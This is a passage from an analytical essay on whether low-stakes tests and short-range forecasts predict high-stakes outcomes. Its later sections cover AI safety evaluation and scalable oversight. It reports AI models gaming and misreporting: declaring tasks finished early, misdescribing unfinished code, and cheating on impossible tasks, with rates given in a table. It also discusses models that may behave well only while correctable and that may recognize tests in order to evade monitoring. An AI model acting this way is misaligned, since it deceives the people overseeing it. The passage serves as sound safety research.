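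The laboratory head could build an index for research programmes if she had the first-year results and ten-year outcomes of many earlier ones. She could use it with some confidence for a programme that resembled those. But her two programmes rest on untested ideas, so good first-year results might not predict the same long-term outcomes as they did for earlier programmes.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

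Forecasters can likewise show within a year or two that they are good at short-range questions, but it takes decades to show the same for long-range ones. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most arguments on the subject consist of anecdotes about famous successes or failures. A properly designed experiment would take at least ten years to give results.

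In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, so the forecasters had a reasonable chance of being right.

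Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. This mildly supports using short-range results as a guide to long-range ones, but two subjects are too few to establish a general pattern. The specialists' advantage depended on a few events. It grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they did so as if there had been a nuclear war.

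Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses, including small samples, crude measures of expertise and little time for the forecasters to think. The original project gave the 25-year questions little attention because few people expected forecasters to show skill that far ahead.

They also describe an error that matters much more at long range. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, then

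chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

An event with a 5% chance in each five-year period has a 23% chance of happening within 25 years. Some people don't account for this and give much the same answer for any length of time. If a forecaster says 5% for both periods, her forecast will be correct for five years but far too low for 25. Someone who saw only her five-year answers couldn't tell whether she understood how risk accumulates.

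### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on shorter-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

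The organizers hoped that short-range questions would help show whose long-range views deserved more trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, compared each person's accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of the risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

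The institute compared people's short-term accuracy with the size of their risk estimates, so this result does not mean that short-term skill fails to predict long-term skill. Testing that would require measuring long-term accuracy too, and nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. If the best estimate lies near the middle of those people gave, skilled forecasters might cluster around it while unskilled ones scatter widely on both sides. The correlation would then be zero even though skill carried over.

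The 38 questions may also have been too weak a test of skill. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. The questions did separate participants from educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But it is easier to tell good forecasters from the public than to rank good forecasters, just as reviewers find it easier to identify poor papers than to rank the accepted ones.

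A noisy measure of skill makes any correlation look smaller. If luck accounts for some of the variation in people's scores, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation that reflects skill)

Suppose, for illustration, that the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is 0.3 and that only a fifth of the variation in scores reflects skill. The expected correlation between scores and estimated risk would then be about 0.13, which would not be statistically significant with 169 people. A result near zero is therefore some evidence against a strong relationship but little evidence against a moderate one.

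The specialists did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but this is only limited evidence for trusting their greater pessimism about AI. Across four benchmarks, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of happening by then. The four benchmarks all reflect the same surge in progress, so they provide less evidence than four independent questions would. Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can also still be wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe. And specialists were less accurate on green hydrogen and carbon capture, where they overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did.

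The job-training researchers had long-term outcomes for 13,725 people, while researchers studying forecasts for 2100 have none. Even the outcome in 2100 may reveal little about which forecasters were better. If one forecaster gives human extinction a 1% chance and another gives it 6%, survival would favour the first by a factor of only about 1.05 (0.99/0.94). Questions that resolve sooner could be more useful. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and should show whether the people who forecast well over three years also did so over eight.

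## Low-stakes tests as evidence about high-stakes behaviour

Whether an AI system is safe to deploy may become clear within weeks, but only after its developer has deployed it, when people may be unable to undo any harm. Developers therefore judge a system by tests in which it can't do much damage. Because the stakes are low, a tester can let the system act, see what it does and stop it, which makes these tests easy to label. But a system's behaviour while people can stop it may depend on different things from its behaviour once they can't.

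### Why nobody can label the dangerous cases beforehand

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, contrasts AI safety with car safety in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Car companies crash test cars, which gives them a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real accident. Drivers also try new cars on quiet roads, which are easier than motorways, but the steering works the same way on both, so a faulty steering wheel would probably show up. If a fault gets through, the worst case is usually a handful of accidents and a recall.

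Karnofsky thinks tests of advanced AI may not show how it will behave when the stakes are high. A system that can tell whether people still have the power to shut it down might behave well until they lose that power. He compares the developer to King Lear, who has only seen how his daughters behave while they depend on him. Lear gives his kingdom to the two who flatter him and discovers their contempt once they rule it.

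Griffin's note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but some of them may die if it doesn't. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient. Researchers who try to make AI more capable have many options between these extremes. For example, they may not know whether a research idea is good, but its effects eventually show up in benchmark scores.

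The most direct alignment experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the resulting catastrophe. Safe alternatives, such as rewarding research that looks good to reviewers, may not select for what matters. Griffin considers it an open question whether any alignment tasks have feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer has to train and test a system on safe inputs, then rely on it to reject opportunities for catastrophic harm. If it accepts one, the developer may not get another try. Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good chance to, and the moon landing shows that some complex engineering works the first time it has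 to. And the system needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it actually encounters.

However, people know far less about an AI system than about an old friend. They may misjudge its behaviour even in safe tests, they understand little about how it makes decisions, and it may be trying to mislead them. Carlsmith adds that safe tests become scarcer as systems become more capable. For example, a system extremely good at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to.

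A clean test record is stronger evidence of safety the more often a dangerous system would fail the tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her system behaves well only while people can correct it. If such a system would pass every low-stakes test, 3,000 passes leave the chance at 10%, just as easy instances can't distinguish two criteria that agree on all of them. If it would mistake one test in 1,000 for a real opportunity and fail it, 3,000 passes lower the chance to about 0.5%. If it would fail only one test in 100,000, they lower the chance to 9.7%. (These figures are invented and assume that a safe system passes every test.) The strong version of the argument therefore becomes more plausible as systems get better at recognizing tests.

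### From test results to a verdict on safety

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. Each round of research ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys that agent and it helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. They argue that the plan could still fail, in these steps:

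1. Researchers can't safely observe whether a powerful system misbehaves when it has the chance. They have to measure substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models.
2. Someone must then judge how much each substitute shows about the real system and combine results that may share the same weaknesses. People's judgment on these tasks is systematically flawed.
3. Agents trained on that judgment learn to produce research that reviewers approve of. The remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.
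4. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose such mistakes. Here, a mistake could lead to the deployment of a dangerous system before anyone notices it.
5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and human approval can't train them to.
6. That leaves two options, which are to train agents on easier tasks and rely on generalization, or to find better ways of judging the hard ones.

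Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, so the second step applies to them too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be worse in this respect. Agents can produce more work than people have time to review carefully, and copies of one model are likely to share the same errors. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent that builds a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

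The fourth step separates this case from the referee who believed in the aether, because physicists could correct his mistake with better experiments and theories. The step applies only once a system can do harm that people can't reverse. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, and developers can learn from those failures.

### Learning to predict honesty tests

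A developer who trains a model on easier tasks is using them as a proxy for what Bowkis and colleagues call the true task. In their honesty example, the proxy is predicting test results and the true task is designing a revealing experiment. Since existing tests have known results, the developer can train on as many as she can run.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 models. Eighty are always honest, 15 are honest only when they expect researchers to be able to check the answer, and 5 lie even then. Her tests use questions with known answers, so 95 models pass. A perfect predictor of the test results would be right about all 100 models. But if she treats "will pass" as "is honest", she will be wrong about 15 of the 95 that pass. More training on this proxy can't help, because the predictor already makes no mistakes on it. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bowkis and colleagues conclude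 that a training proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it.

Training on the proxy could still teach a model more than the proxy requires. To predict test results well, the model may have to learn a lot about why other models behave as they do, and it could use that knowledge to design an experiment that separates the 15 from the 80. This is the elicitation reply again, except that some of the knowledge comes from training on the proxy. But the proxy doesn't reward telling the two groups apart, because their test results are identical.

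The developer could ask the predictor to design such an experiment, but someone would then have to judge whether the design would work, and that judgment is the true task. Bowkis and colleagues therefore see only two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict what training on the proxy will produce, or they could get better at judging the true task. In the second case, the developer could train on the true task directly, though using the proxy might still take fewer resources.

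Performance must also carry over from training to deployment. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about this because developers can continue training a system on data from its use. That should help with gradual changes in what users ask for, but not with a rare opportunity for catastrophic harm, because the data would arrive too late to prevent it.

### Behaviour on tasks that are hard to check

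There is some evidence that current systems behave worse where checking is harder. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that, in his experience, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, unusual kinds of software work, and work that a program couldn't easily check.

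In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

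A second AI system that reviewed the work caught some of these problems, but misleading reports sometimes fooled it. Greenblatt found that reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poorly correlated with real progress, partly because attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded apparent success. On such tasks, work can look finished when it isn't, just as the familiar cue can fail to match merit on hard proposals.

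This account comes from one observer, who warns that he gives models harder and longer tasks than most people do. His hard-to-check tasks were often also hard to carry out, and he couldn't always tell bad behaviour from lack of ability. He gave a 70% chance that the problems would greatly diminish within a year on tasks like his. But he thought similar ones would very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree.

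Developers have also measured cheating by giving models impossible programming tasks. The tester knows any apparent success is false, so these tasks are easy to label, even though an ordinary user might not spot the cheating. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces Anthropic's results on how often its models tried to cheat.

| Model | No special instruction | With an instruction against cheating |
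| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit about 40 attempts per model. If so, the differences in the first column could easily be chance, but the drop for Opus 4.7, from 18 attempts to 5, probably isn't. A change in the instructions therefore had a large effect on behaviour, and a developer who tested with one set of instructions could badly misjudge behaviour under another. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also falsely claimed, in 29% of samples, to have completed an impossible task.

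The rates on ordinary work look very different. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a test on real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. In about 0.25% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The models and behaviours differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But a developer who looked only at ordinary tasks would have seen few problems and learned little about what the system does when it can't succeed honestly.

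Cheating can also make a system's capabilities harder to measure. METR, a research organization, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for the model was either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

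None of these tasks put the world at risk. The results show that behaviour can change with how difficult the work is, how easily people can check it and what instructions the system has. They give only indirect evidence about whether behaviour also changes with the stakes.

### Whether a system can recognize a test

Stakes can change a system's behaviour if the system notices when it is being tested. Forkast reports that OpenAI found more "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how to do well on the test itself, in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on evaluation and training tasks. This measure misses reasoning that a model doesn't write out. A higher rate also doesn't show that the model would behave worse if it thought nobody was testing it.

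Good results are harder to interpret when a system can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a developer changes how she trains a system and then finds fewer cases of deception. Karnofsky points out that the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving her, or better at judging when she would catch it. The last would still be useful where people audit the system often, but it would offer no protection once no one could audit or stop the system.

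Developers can make tests look more like ordinary use by building them from real conversations. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. OpenAI warns that usage changes over time and that the full range of real situations is difficult to reconstruct. This method also can't supply high-stakes cases, because past conversations with a chatbot contain no real opportunity to take power from people.

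People's answers to imagined moral choices can also be a poor guide to what they do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told participants that five mice would get an electric shock unless they pressed a button to shock one mouse instead. No mouse got a shock. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button. People were also more willing to press it when they thought the choice was real than when they only imagined it.

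This is one experiment on one kind of choice, and it tested people rather than language models. Its closest parallel in AI is asking a system what it would do, as in surveys of models' moral beliefs. A test that gives the system tools and lets it act should be better evidence, provided the system treats the situation as real.

### Building up from research that experiments can check

A developer who can't test the dangerous cases might still learn how systems generalize by studying safe ones. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. People need judgment to interpret an experiment, but further experiments can show that the interpretation was wrong. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or working out an overall safety strategy, which people can evaluate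 only by thinking and arguing about it.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first, then using it to improve how people and AI systems evaluate the other research. To estimate how a system would do on physics problems too hard for people to judge, researchers could train it at one level of difficulty and test it at the next, using two levels that people can still judge. They could also test a system in a vast number of safe situations, which psychologists can't do with people, then find the situations that lead to bad behaviour and study what they have in common.

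He is "cautiously optimistic" that this could produce a system as good at alignment research as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. That is a more modest goal than making a superintelligence safe. Assessing the system's safety would still be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of the risk.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner show how much agents can achieve with experimental feedback. They asked agents based on Opus 4.8 to train small models to avoid ten kinds of failure, including deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, and methods that significantly reduced general ability on separate tests were rejected. Chen and colleagues set aside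 a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on the benchmark they hadn't seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced bad behaviour in simulated multi-turn conversations. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. This suggests that a varied set of training proxies can be much better than a single one. Similarly, adding patients with inflamed bowels would have improved the early studies of the CEA test.

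Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could use benchmarks to tell whether a method worked. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about tasks where people have to rely on fallible human judgment instead. They found that improvements can transfer from some safe tests to others, which counts against the strong version of the argument when the tests differ by about that much. No test in the study gave a model real power over people.

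A developer could try to close some of this gap by gradually giving a system more freedom, as in the proposal to raise the difficulty of questions in small steps. If the system kept behaving well, she would have some reason to expect good behaviour at the next step. Carlsmith thinks that getting the first dangerous step right would be meaningful evidence about the approach, though later steps would carry further risks. But this reasoning fails if the system behaves well at every step only because the harm it could do isn't yet worth getting caught for. Carlsmith acknowledges that systems can defeat studies of how behaviour generalizes by deliberately misleading researchers, so a developer would need other ways to detect such systems.

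### Splitting the verdict into smaller judgments

Another reply is that people could divide a safety assessment into smaller questions, answer the ones they can judge and combine the answers. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and a person may need to settle only the one point that the whole argument depends on.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if each smaller question is easier than the original, but they don't know how often that is true for alignment research. One of their examples is judging how relevant an experiment on a model organism (a model deliberately trained to misbehave) is to whether the next agent is scheming. Reviewers can check that the researchers ran the experiment correctly and still disagree about its relevance. Existing methods assume that a person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. The checklists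 in *MoReBench* likewise didn't settle how to weigh the considerations in a moral dilemma.

The answers are also hard to combine, because pieces of evidence can share a weakness. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that would be certain if the agent weren't scheming and would have a one in three chance if it were. If the results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000.

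Suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how such agents work, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers would have reported reassuring results whether or not the agent was scheming. Given that possibility, the ten papers lower the chance of scheming only to about 2.4%, and another hundred based on the same assumption would hardly lower it further. Reviewers could check every paper, find no mistakes, and still approve an estimate that is too low by a factor of several thousand.

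A developer who knows about the shared assumption can allow for it. Safety engineers have proposed using Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help. But the map can include only the connections that someone has noticed. Asking an AI agent to pick a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

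Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has shown. People could check these studies more easily than the original research. The developer would score them by how well another agent could use them to predict the original research's conclusions. But this score is another training proxy, because studies that reproduced a mistaken conclusion would also score well.

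### Two stand-ins for the hard judgment

To find out whether any of these methods work, researchers need judgments that are hard for the people or systems in the test but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose using either tasks that experts can judge easily and novices can't, or research finished after the model's training data ended.

The test with experts and novices is a form of Cotra's sandwiching, in which experts grade what novices achieve with an AI system. Carlsmith's example is physicists who don't know string theory well trying to reproduce recent results in the field with an AI system. *Automation collapse* describes a version in which the people who supply the reference answers have extra context instead of extra expertise.

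A novice may struggle to judge string theory for some of the same reasons that anyone would struggle to judge an advanced system's work. She can't follow every step, and a confident but mistaken argument may persuade her. The test can therefore show whether a method helps people supervise work beyond their own ability. But the experts' verdicts are used as the correct answers, so the test can't detect a mistake that the experts share. The test also requires a subject in which experts are reliable, and they aren't reliable on all research judgments, as the low agreement on most pairs in TASTE shows.

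Finished research comes closer to the original difficulty. Experts may have been unsure or wrong about how a project would turn out, and the result later provides an answer that doesn't depend on their opinion. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished projects to compare training proxies. They also suggest giving agents a project's notes, code and other records and measuring how well they continue the work.

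The supply of such research is limited. If a model's training data ended a year ago, the test can include only questions that researchers have settled since then. These will tend to have short causal chains and clear experiments, so they share some of the features that make instances easy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose data ended earlier, which would provide more cases, but a weaker model may not generalize the way the model the developer plans to deploy does.

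| Source of difficulty in judging safety | Tasks easy for experts and hard for novices | Finished research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge can't follow all the reasoning | Yes | Sometimes |
| Experts share a misconception | No, their verdicts count as the truth | Sometimes |
| The answer emerges only later | Usually not | Yes, but within a fairly short time |
| Finding out could cause a catastrophe | No | No |

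The last row shows the most serious gap, and no choice of tasks can close it, because researchers can't routinely test on cases where finding out the answer would cause a catastrophe. A developer can still use the stand-ins to reject methods, since a method that can't help a novice judge string theory is unlikely to help an expert judge a superintelligence. Success on the stand-ins is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how a system behaves when it has real power.

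The stand-ins also provide little evidence about systems that are trying to look safe, unless researchers deliberately build that behaviour into the test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The first team knows where the errors are, so the researchers can count how many the second team misses. But the errors will be of kinds that someone thought to ask for or that the agent can already invent, and a more capable system may make other kinds.
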